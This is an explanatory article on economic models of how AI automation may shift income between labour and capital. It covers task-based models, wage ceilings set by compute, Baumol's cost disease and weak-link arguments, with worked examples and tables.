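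The calculation also depends on an assumption about which tasks are automated first. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks being automated use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task people still do, so people are relatively unproductive at them. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as complicated mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines. Nobody has tested the assumption directly, though Jones and Tonetti say future work could.

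With ε at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the crowding of workers into fewer tasks adds about 2.4 percentage points a year to the growth of A_L, slightly more than its total growth. People therefore improved very little at any given task, unless some other source of productivity was shrinking. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible once the statistics count gains from education separately. A graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950. Since total productivity did grow, machines must have improved faster than people, by at least 3.6 points a year in private business as a whole and at least 3.2 in each of the narrower sectors.

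Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if the division of tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared, and by 2023 the capital share would have been close to zero instead of 42 per cent. Better machines thus raised the labour share while automation lowered it, and only the combination produced the rough stability that economists wanted to explain. On a smaller scale, the income of computers rose to 4.3 per cent of value added in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously.

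The growth rates of A_L and A_K are much firmer than the gap between machines and people, because they hardly depend on ε and do not involve the AI tool. When Jones and Tonetti presented the work in January 2026 with ε at 0.5, they reported growth rates of 2.4 and −1.2 per cent. The gap was 6.2 points in that version, but it is 2.2 points if ε is 0.1. If machines took over tasks at half the rate that the AI tool estimated, the gap is only 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. The task list contains only work that existed in 1950, so it misses people who moved into new kinds of work and probably overstates how far workers crowded into old ones.

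Another result, that switching to a machine does not in itself raise productivity, depends on automation being gradual. In the model, a firm switches when the costs are equal, so the gains come afterwards as the machine keeps improving. A sudden jump in what AI can do would raise productivity at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found steady improvement across many tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. In Demirer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a small improvement in quality can bring a disproportionate gain when AI performs a chain of steps.

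Even a perfect measurement of the past might reveal little about AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of systems that carry what they learn from one task to another. In Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, the capital share ends at zero, 100 per cent or roughly today's level, depending on whether machines eventually perform every task.

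### Falling share, rising wages

Like the example with 100 tasks, Autor and Kausik's theorem about the wage-maximising labour share starts from the identity that the average wage equals the labour share times output per hour. Automation that lowers the share reduces wages directly but raises them indirectly by increasing output per hour. Wages are highest where the two effects cancel. The theorem does not show where that point lies, so Autor and Kausik estimate it.

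They fit a CES function to American data from 1954 to 2019 and to data for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to about 2021. They estimate that the labour share in all twelve countries was above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, they estimate that a one per cent fall in the labour share, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent of output, raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent. The American share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year over the period, and they attribute about 16 per cent of real wage growth to this fall. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly, which they estimate cost workers about 6 per cent of their wage growth.

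The estimate assumes competitive markets. The identity holds in any market, but output need not rise when the labour share falls. If a firm gains market power and raises its prices, its owners take a larger share without any increase in output. Autor and Kausik accept that wages would fall in that case. They also list market structure, weaker unions and globalisation among the leading explanations for the decline, alongside technology. The 16 per cent figure rests on attributing the whole decline to innovation and capital accumulation, but the data they use cannot separate these from the other causes. If market power had caused the whole decline, with no effect on output, the falling share would have reduced wages by about 0.1 per cent a year.

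There is a more basic problem with units. Their estimate of σ for the United States is 0.92, which is close to Cobb-Douglas, so their function is approximately

output per hour = A × k^(1−λ)

where k is capital per hour of work, λ is the labour share and A is total factor productivity. Automation lowers λ and so raises the exponent on k. If k is greater than 1, a higher exponent means more output. If k is less than 1, it means less. American capital per hour is around 180 dollars in their data, judging by the size of the estimate, so automation appears to raise output a great deal. But the same capital is also 0.18 thousand dollars, and with k at 0.18 automation appears to *reduce* output.

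A one per cent fall in the labour share changes the average wage by roughly (λ ln k − 1) per cent, leaving out a small correction for σ. With λ at 0.6, the wage rises by 2.1 per cent if k is measured in dollars and falls by 2.0 per cent if k is measured in thousands of dollars. The constant in Autor and Kausik's regression cannot absorb this difference, because the effect of changing units varies with the labour share. They convert yen and other currencies into euros to make the countries comparable. If they had left Japan's capital in yen, k would have been 134 times larger, and the estimated wage gain from a one per cent fall in the Japanese labour share would have been nearly three percentage points higher.

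k should be replaced by the ratio in the first column of the table above, which compares what machines cost in the tasks they take over with what the workers who did them before cost. Because it is a ratio of costs, it has no units. In the model with fixed spending shares, the American estimate amounts to assuming that machines do newly automated tasks for less than one per cent of what workers cost. Autor and Kausik's data don't measure this ratio. Their theorem, which is only that some labour share maximises wages for a given amount of capital per hour, still holds. But the 16 per cent figure and the finding that all twelve countries are above that share no longer follow.

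## The case that capital ends up with nearly all income

Two centuries of automation have not driven the labour share to zero, because some of the work has always required people. Some economists expect AI to remove that requirement. If machines can do every task, an economy can add machines without running short of workers to operate them, and the owners of the machines may receive nearly all of the economy's growing income.

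In December 2025 Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented this argument as a correction to the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) argued that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow without end unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. This requires capital's share to stay high as capital accumulates, so capital and labour must be gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital and labour were gross complements, but that full automation will probably make him right about the future.

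Most estimates of σ are below 1, and there are other reasons to think that labour has been the scarce input. If σ had been well above 1, it would be a coincidence that the capital share stayed roughly constant for centuries while the capital stock grew enormously. Inventors would also have focused on improving capital. In an economy where a hundred workers and a thousand robots do the same job, making the robots one per cent better is worth ten times as much as making the workers one per cent better. Yet most innovation has saved labour. Finally, if capital could already sustain growth by itself, each new technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but the richest economies have grown at a steady pace. This last argument is weaker, because capital cannot necessarily sustain growth when σ is only slightly above 1.

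Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both had less capital relative to output than before or since. Capital's share of income also fell, though it should have risen if σ was below 1. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that capital's share and the capital stock moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and accounted for depreciation and changing prices.

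Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn a lot, but production would not need them. Their strongest argument for expecting this outcome is that if the economy keeps growing and the labour share stays above some fixed level, wages must rise without limit. A machine that can replace a worker has a finite cost, so wages eventually exceed it and firms buy the machine. This argument does not depend on a forecast of σ, but it fails for goods that customers want a person to provide, such as live concerts. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls such goods "human-intrinsic", and the main dispute is over how much people will spend on them.

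### A ceiling on wages

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, turns this reasoning into a model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computing power, or "compute", can eventually do any kind of work, and that each kind needs a certain amount of it. Suppose that 10 units of compute can replicate an hour of an accountant's work and 40 units an hour of a plumber's, including the energy for the physical part. Suppose each unit produces two dollars of output wherever firms use it. No firm will then pay the accountant more than 20 dollars an hour or the plumber more than 80. If compute grows a hundredfold, the economy's output grows almost as much, but these wage ceilings stay the same.

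Once compute can do every essential task, adding compute expands all of those tasks together. With constant returns, this is enough to keep output growing, so the value of a unit of compute does not fall as more is added. From then on, the contributions of compute and people to output add together, whereas before they multiplied each other's productivity.

Restrepo explains why people could not keep a valuable niche in "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, even if they specialised in what they do relatively best, as countries do in trade. If machines produced all the food and people did all the scientific research, food output would grow with compute while research stayed fixed. The price of research would rise until firms used compute for research too. Other work is "supplementary", meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality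 and design. People may keep this work for ever, but their pay stays below the cost of automating it, since firms would otherwise replace them.

The labour share therefore cannot exceed the compute equivalent of all human workers divided by total compute. Restrepo uses the brain as a rough measure of one worker's equivalent, at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10^21. Eight billion brains then match 8,000 to 8 million times today's computers, so compute would have to double 13 to 23 times to equal them. If compute reached 10^30 operations a second, the labour share could be at most 0.8 per cent, even with the high figure for the brain. The limit of zero applies to the very long run, though AI may need much less compute than a brain to do many jobs.

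Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn more in this world than they did before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his model means compute can do all work. He imagines sending one per cent of the workforce to a zone without compute, where they produce as they did before. If they could earn more there than in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently.

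The comparison is with an economy that has no compute. Today's workers already use computers, and some earn high wages because their skills are scarce and computers make those skills more valuable. In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this point, saying it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that the owners of AI firms might gain enough political power to stop paying workers their marginal product. The proof also fails if production needs something scarce that compute cannot replace, because the people in the zone would have to compete for it.

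How painful the transition is for workers depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout and no group's pay jumps. If algorithms are scarce, firms have spare compute and automate each task as soon as they learn how. A group of workers may then earn very high pay while its last task is the only one machines cannot do, and lose that premium suddenly when the task is automated.

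Thompson and colleagues expect a slow transition. They cite an analysis of computer vision that found people would stay cheaper than automation for many tasks for decades, even if its cost halved every year.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Wages can fall towards such a ceiling from above. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them and assume that automation advances along this ranking. In their model, tasks are gross complements, so the elasticity of substitution between them, ε, is below 1. One unit of capital replaces one unit of labour in any task that a machine can do.

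While labour is scarce, people do only the tasks that machines cannot do. Further automation raises their pay by making the economy more productive, but lowers it by crowding them into fewer tasks. In one example, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and ε is 0.2, pay rises to nearly seven times its starting level by the time machines do 82 per cent of the tasks. It then falls by 85 per cent, back to its starting level, by the time machines can do 91 per cent. At that point so few tasks need people that some workers have to compete with machines on tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns.

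Saving can delay or prevent this, because more machines make the remaining human work scarcer. The outcome is a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh first study an economy in which some tasks always remain for people. With the values they use in their simulations, three ranges emerge:

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Pay in the long run | Labour share in the long run |
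|---|---|---|
| Less than 9% | Grows as fast as output | Settles above zero |
| 9% to 18% | Grows, but more slowly than output | Tends to zero |
| More than 18% | Falls to what a machine earns and stays there | Tends to zero |

Korinek and Suh state in their proposition that the labour share tends to one in the middle range. This looks like a mistake, because output grows faster than pay at the growth rates they give. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to estimate a rate of only 1.7 per cent a year for the United States since 1950, which is well within the safe range.

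If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, machines eventually do all of them and no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year as capital accumulation catches up with automation.

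How far the wage falls depends on how much machines would cost in tasks that no machine yet does, which today's data cannot determine. In the calibrated model, the wage falls by 64 per cent, from about 1.4 units to 0.5. It ends there because one unit of capital can do all the work of one worker, which amounts to a robot that costs less than half a year of a worker's output. Today's output, capital stock, labour share and ε would be exactly the same if machines did 40 per cent of tasks, rather than the 61 per cent that Korinek and Suh assume, and such a robot cost two and a half years of a worker's output. Full automation would then reduce the wage by only 17 per cent.

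The main simulations also leave out any technical progress besides automation. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, the returns to both capital and labour rise, and growth can accelerate without limit.

### Pay when machines can do everything

In the revised version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek call the fall in the labour share a robust result of full automation. They find that wages may rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and which technologies improve.

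If machines are perfect substitutes for people, output is A_K K + A_L L. The wage is then A_L, and more capital or better machines do not change it. This can be a good wage, because people in an economy with robots still have tools. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, suppose each worker has 300,000 dollars of equipment, produces 100,000 dollars a year and earns 60,000. The other 40,000 is a return of about 13 per cent on the equipment. A robot that does everything a worker does is worth buying if it costs less than 450,000 dollars, because at the same rate of return that much equipment would earn 60,000 a year.

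If a robot costs exactly 450,000 dollars, pay stops rising but does not fall. Each new robot gets as much equipment as each worker already has, so adding robots is like adding people to an economy that saves enough to equip them. If a robot costs 100,000 dollars, firms shift investment from equipment into robots until there is only 67,000 dollars of equipment for each worker or robot. Pay drops to about 33,000 dollars and stays there however much capital accumulates.

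If people and machines are gross substitutes but complement each other a little, more machines raise the average wage even as the labour share falls, as in the earlier examples with σ at 2. Some workers could still lose, since machines may replace one kind of labour perfectly and complement another. Korinek and Suh also simulate this case, and find that a shrinking group of superstars earns ever-higher pay while automation devalues the work of most others.

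Scarce land or minerals can reduce wages, because more robots leave less land for each worker. Suppose that natural resources always receive ten per cent of income, that machines are perfect substitutes for people, and that the combined amount of human and machine work rises a thousandfold. The wage then halves. If natural resources receive five per cent, which Trammell and Patel give as their rough global share today, the wage falls by 29 per cent.

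Pay can also fall without any shortage of land, if capital moves out of the work that uses people. Suppose robots produce by themselves in one sector, while in another people work with machines and the exponent on capital is 0.4. If the robots become twice as productive, investors move capital into their sector until returns are equal again, which leaves workers with fewer machines and cuts their pay by 37 per cent. To keep pay from falling, labour-augmenting technology would have to improve at least two thirds as fast as the robots. The rule that capital-augmenting progress raises wages in a two-factor economy doesn't apply here, because it assumes that all uses of capital improve equally.

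### When accumulation stops

A rising capital share might also stop well short of 100 per cent. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make capital and labour gross substitutes and push the capital share up. But he thinks Trammell and Patel jump from there to an extreme outcome, when the share might instead settle at 60 or 80 per cent.

Albrecht names two ways for the labour share to reach zero. One is perfect substitution, which he wrongly thinks makes labour worthless however much capital exists. If output is A_K K + A_L L, an extra worker always adds A_L. If a robot were one per cent cheaper than a worker, firms would replace her only if her wage could not fall by one per cent. The labour share is A_L L divided by output, so it tends to zero only if the stock of machines grows without limit. In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in effective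 capital cut the labour share to 13 per cent but left pay unchanged.

Unless something else drives the wage down, capital can therefore end up with nearly all income only by his other route, in which capital keeps growing faster than labour. His objection to this route is stronger. People save only if they expect a sufficient return, which Albrecht puts at three to five per cent a year after depreciation. The return on capital falls as capital accumulates. When σ is above 1, it falls towards a positive floor, and accumulation continues for ever only if that floor is high enough to cover depreciation and the return that savers require.

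A simpler version of the model, with a fixed saving rate, shows when capital ends up with nearly all income. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and receives 40 per cent of income. People save 20 per cent of income, and each year the economy needs new capital equal to six per cent of its existing stock to cover wear and equip new workers. Machines suddenly become ten times as productive, while labour-augmenting technology stays the same.

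Accumulation stops when saving just covers that six per cent, which happens when capital is worth 3.33 years of output. Effective capital per unit of output is then 10 × 3.33/3, or about 11.1 times its old level. By the share formula, the new capital share is 0.4 times 11.1 to the power (σ − 1)/σ, which is 89 per cent with σ at 1.5. Pay ends up at 31 times its old level and output per worker at 174 times, though this takes a very long time. The capital share jumps to 59 per cent at once and reaches only about 75 per cent after 30 years.

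With σ at 2, the formula gives a capital share of 133 per cent, which is impossible, so capital grows for ever and its share of income tends to 100 per cent. In the long run, output per worker grows by about 4.7 per cent a year without any further progress, and pay grows by about 2.3 per cent. In this example, capital grows without limit when σ is above about 1.6.

The result also depends on how fast capital wears out. The table gives the capital share in the long run after the same tenfold improvement:

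| Capital to replace or add each year | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 89% | Tends to 100% |
| 12% | 71% | 94% |
| 30% | 52% | 60% |

Albrecht considers depreciation of 30 per cent a year plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. He then adds the return that savers require, which gives a hurdle rate of 33 per cent. He argues that the rapid progress that makes it easy to substitute capital for labour also makes last year's machines obsolete, so investors need a higher return to buy them.

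But obsolescence can't permanently hold the capital share down. Most of his 30 per cent replacement rate comes from new chips being better or cheaper than old ones, which still do as many calculations as before. Better and cheaper chips raise effective capital, and this raises the capital share when σ is above 1. If progress ends, so does obsolescence, and the replacement rate falls towards the rate of ordinary wear. If progress continues, each dollar saved buys more and more computing power. In the example, a hundredfold improvement in machines is enough for capital to grow without limit at either value of σ, even with 30 per cent replacement.

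Progress in chips could slow before then. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year around 2000 but by only 8 per cent a year by 2013. They warn that if the cost of doing each task with AI falls too slowly, compute may never grow large enough for Restrepo's results to apply. The labour share would then stop falling at some positive level.

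Albrecht also mentions land as a reason for returns to fall. A shortage of land or minerals would limit the growth of capital, but wages would still fall. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that receives ten per cent of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years, even if machines take over only one per cent of the remaining tasks a year. The minerals limit how much capital people want to accumulate, while automation continues. Wages eventually fall to the minimum return that savers need to replace a machine and keep their money invested, which is about a tenth of the wage at the start of the main simulations.

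## The case that scarce human work keeps its share

If machines do almost all the work but not all of it, income may flow to the work that people still do. In the eighteenth century, 80 to 90 per cent of American workers farmed, and less than 2 per cent do now. Machines plant, harvest and mill nearly all the grain, but as Benjamin Jones (2026) points out in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, workers still get most of national income, income per worker is about 25 times what it was, and the makers of combine harvesters are a tiny part of the economy.

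A pound of corn kernels costs about 10 cents at the farm gate, while a pound of corn chips costs about 4 dollars. Most of the difference pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and shops, where many tasks still need people. Benjamin Jones concludes that workers should hope AI is far better than people at the tasks it takes over, because its output then costs very little and spending moves to the work it cannot do.

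### Baumol's cost disease

The American economist William Baumol gave the classic account of this shift in spending in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). It divided the economy into a sector where output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and one where it hardly changes, such as teaching or live music. If productivity and wages in factories both rise by two per cent a year, the labour cost of each factory good stays the same. A half-hour horn quintet always takes two and a half hours of work, but the players' pay has to keep up with factory pay or they will leave for better-paid jobs, as Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains with the example of a cellist in a string quartet. The concert therefore costs two per cent more every year and twice as much after 35 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

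The outcome depends on demand. If people keep buying concerts and factory goods in the same proportions, more and more workers have to move into the slow sector, and the whole economy's growth falls towards zero. If people instead spend a fixed fraction of their income on concerts, they attend fewer and fewer concerts for each factory good they buy.

Baumol's model cannot show how income divides between labour and capital, because it leaves out every cost except labour. It also assumes that factories compete with orchestras for workers. If factories employed nobody, their rising productivity would not raise cellists' wages, which would depend only on what listeners were willing to pay.

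Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, add machines to Baumol's account. In their model, as in Jones and Tonetti's, automation raises the capital share while more machines lower it, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them. In their simulation of steady automation, the capital share climbs from zero to about a third and stays there, even as the fraction of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. Aghion, Jones and Jones add that the outcome depends on how fast automation advances, which they don't know enough to model properly.

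### Weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production around the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One faulty part ruined a machine whose other parts worked. Charles Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, used the same idea to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. Tasks are weak links when production cannot do without them, so that the scarcest one limits total output. In the task model, this means that ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1:

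Y = [Y₁^((ε−1)/ε) + Y₂^((ε−1)/ε) + …]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. With two tasks and ε = 0.5, this becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the economy performs 2 units of each task, output is 1. If machines then perform the first task in unlimited amounts, 1/Y₁ falls to zero and output rises to 2, the most that 2 units of the second task allow.

The same reasoning gives the gain from making any group of tasks infinitely productive. Let s be the fraction of income that the group receives now. In the long formula, s is also the group's fraction of the sum in brackets. As the tasks become limitless their terms vanish, the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value, and

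output after / output before = (1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about two per cent of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited software would make the economy only two per cent larger if ε is 0.5. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP. With ε at 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19 per cent (they report 18). With ε at 0.75, output would more than triple, so the small gains depend on a low ε. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a later calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 per cent. The formula gives that figure when ε is 0.2.

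This calculation leaves out what happens to the people who used to do the automated work, and that determines who gains. Suppose cognitive workers, manual workers and machines each start with a third of income, the two groups of workers are equally large, and ε is 0.3. Now suppose AI does all the cognitive work at no cost, and the former cognitive workers can do manual work as well as anyone.

| Stage | Output | Labour share | Average pay |
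|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 67% | – |
| Cognitive workers are idle | +19% | 50% | −11% |
| They take up manual work, with the same number of machines | +48% | 17% | −63% |
| The stock of machines has grown as much as output | 2.7 times as large | 67% | 2.7 times as high |

In the third row, machines are the scarce input. Twice as many people do the manual tasks, but the economy has no more trucks or buildings than before, so their owners earn high returns. Real firms would give some of the machines' tasks back to people, so pay would fall by less. Over time the high returns pay for more machines, and if people save a constant fraction of their income, the ratio of capital to output returns to its old level. Labour is then scarce again, and workers gain a great deal.

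Weak links can therefore protect workers in the long run without protecting them during the change. In this example, the labour share also ends where it began. Benjamin Jones expects the share to rise as machines become extremely cheap, but that rise happens when machines improve at tasks they already do.

Within a single occupation, the argument depends on whether AI does the whole job. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones recalls the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because they do many things besides reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does all of their work.

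### The income of computers

Computing offers a test of whether an input earns a smaller share of income as it becomes abundant. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of income that goes to computers rose from 3.7 per cent at the start of the boom to a peak of 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as it would if ε were below 1. If computing substituted easily for everything else, its share should have risen as its use grew.

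There is good evidence that computers' share of income fell after 2000, but weaker evidence that workers gained. The overall labour share fell too, so the income that computers lost did not go to labour as a whole. Putting computers to new uses raises their share, while making existing uses cheaper lowers it. AI could therefore take a rising share, as computers did in the 1990s, for as long as firms keep finding new work for it. The figures, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2024, also leave out most of the recent investment in AI.

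### Three futures that look alike

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with a model in which research produces ideas, and ideas make machines and people more productive. Better machines lead to more automation, which raises output. A fixed fraction of output goes to research, so higher output means more research. But ideas get harder to find, and people improve at their tasks by only 0.5 per cent a year.

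Their version of March 2026 has three cases, which differ only in the hardest tasks:

| The hardest tasks | Capital share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines never do the last 3% | Falls to zero | Falls to the rate at which people improve |
| Machines eventually do every task | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| The human fraction shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36% | Keeps rising, and may explode |

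In the first case the machines' output becomes practically unlimited, so total output depends on the few tasks that people do. Workers then get nearly all the income, though the economy grows slowly. In the second case they get nearly none, a difference that comes from three per cent of tasks.

Jones and Tonetti run each case with two sets of numbers. The first assumes AI continues the trend in American private business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second assumes the whole economy has the 9.5-point gap they measure in the computer industry.

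With the private-business numbers, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023 and that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of those tasks each year. At that rate the human fraction would take almost 110 years to fall to 3 per cent. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so the fall takes less time, but until then machines do not reach the tasks that separate the three cases. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. Decades of data would therefore not show whether a country was heading for a labour share of zero or of 100 per cent.

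With the computer-industry numbers, growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. An infinite income is a sign that the model has left out some limit. In the third case growth explodes while workers keep about 64 per cent of income, so explosive growth and a high labour share are compatible.

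The figures differ between versions, but every version keeps the three cases. Charles Jones's February 2026 slides put the stable capital share at 37 per cent, and his May slides put it at 38. In the May version, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor discusses a version with ε at 0.2.

The stable capital share of 36 per cent partly reflects the data used to calibrate the model. The share equals 1/(μ(1−ε)), where μ measures how quickly machines' productivity falls relative to people's as tasks get harder. Jones and Tonetti chose μ to fit the capital shares and automation levels of 1950 to 2023. A value of 3.93 gives 36 per cent. (They print 3.46, which would give 41 per cent, and seem to have swapped it with another parameter.) If AI made the hardest tasks easier for machines and μ fell to 2.5, the capital share would settle at 57 per cent.

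### Whether the last weak links are human

The weak-link argument shows that income goes to whatever is scarce, but not that people will be scarce. Bayesian Investor expects weak links to keep limiting growth after 2030 but thinks most of them will be things like energy. The value of ε would then no longer protect workers, since scarcity would enrich the owners of power stations, land and minerals. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. As long as some essential task needs people, though, both people and resources are scarce, and how income is split between them depends on which grows more slowly relative to demand.

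Robots are central to this dispute. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. He argues that robots can now learn new tasks much as people do, and that the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering problems. His evidence is mostly laboratory demonstrations of dexterity and the trend in software, so the date is a guess about how well progress in software will carry over to physical work. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the Pentagon's research agency held a race for them in 2005. That history is a good reason for caution about timing, but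 it is weaker evidence about systems that learn many tasks at once.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to Restrepo's model, in which compute can eventually do all work. If compute is limited, people keep some essential physical work, even if machines could do it, as long as automating it takes enough compute. If compute grows without limit, people keep such work only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, however much compute is available. The case for scarce human work is therefore much easier to make for the next few decades than for the very long run.

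Another objection is that automation may no longer follow the past rates that Jones and Tonetti use. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research organisation METR has measured a steady lengthening of the tasks agents can complete, which Bayesian Investor cites as a sign that the old trend has broken. The weak-link reply is that software is a small part of the economy, and even perfect software would add little to output. That reply fails if the same systems learn other work just as quickly.

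In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the labour share tends to zero if more than 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks are automated each year. That rate is more than twice the 4.2 per cent that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the computer industry. At 9 per cent, the human fraction of tasks would fall from 19 to 3 per cent in about 20 years. Many people who work on AI expect automation to be at least that fast.

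Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the model's logic as well as its numbers. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage, but real inventors focus on bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. If scarce human work becomes very well paid, the remaining occupations therefore become more attractive targets for automation. Coey also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and that AI may act like a growing population of digital workers, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour.

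*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models one version of this objection. In the model, machines get better at a task as they gather data from doing it. When tasks are gross complements, firms put more capital into tasks for which they have little data, because those tasks limit production. Machines therefore improve at newly automated tasks about as fast as at old ones. Automation outweighs Baumol's effect, and the capital share rises to 100 per cent even though ε is below 1.

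Jones and Tonetti's model includes some of this pressure, since rising wages lead firms to automate more tasks. Labour still keeps 64 per cent of income in the third case, because each remaining task is harder for machines than the one before. The disagreement is over how steeply the difficulty rises for the last tasks, and data on past automation cannot settle this because machines have not yet reached them. Coey grants that suggesting changes is much easier than building a better model.

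### Paying for a person

Some work might stay human even if machines could do it perfectly. Baumol distinguished goods for which labour is only a means from services in which labour "is itself the end product". People buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, but parents judge a school partly by how many pupils each teacher has. Charles Jones suggests that people may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people. Benjamin Jones doubts that full automation will come soon, partly because it would require people to want robots to serve them in almost everything.

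A preference for human service preserves some jobs, but labour keeps a large share of income only if people go on spending a large part of their income on those services as everything else becomes cheap. Suppose human services receive 20 per cent of spending, all of which goes to the people who provide them, and machines make everything else. Now suppose the output of machine-made goods rises a hundredfold while the supply of human services stays the same.

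| Elasticity of substitution between human services and machine-made goods | Labour share | Machine-made goods that a worker's pay can buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% → 96% | 10,000 times as many |
| 1 | 20% → 20% | 100 times as many |
| 2 | 20% → 2% | 10 times as many |

Workers become richer in every row, but in the last one they receive almost none of the economy's income. The table also assumes that tastes don't change as people grow richer. If human service is a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger fraction of their income on it as they grow richer, the labour share would be higher than the table shows.

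Baumol's own examples are mixed. American families kept paying for college as it became more expensive, and shops employed a growing part of the workforce. But large private houses with many servants almost disappeared, even among the wealthy, and handmade furniture and tailored clothes became a small luxury trade. Recordings and broadcasts became close substitutes for live performance, and theatre audiences shrank. Some of the work passed to amateurs who act, cook and make pottery for pleasure, and their unpaid hours add nothing to the labour share.

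## Why the labour share has fallen so far

The American labour share has already fallen a long way, and economists have argued for two decades about why. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports on a November 2026 speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Barr said that workers received between 60 and 65 per cent of income after the Second World War and that the share began to fall in 2001. The fall sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year.

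In the official US series for businesses outside farming, the labour share fell from 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000 to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) takes the older figure from a page that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2017. The Bureau has revised its data since, so the 11-point fall is approximate. If workers received 63.9 per cent of today's output, their pay would be about a fifth higher.

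Most of the fall happened long before generative AI. In Phillips's chart of the series, the share is mostly between 54 and 57 per cent from 2010 onwards. It therefore fell by at least about seven points between 2000 and 2010, and by comparatively little over the next decade.

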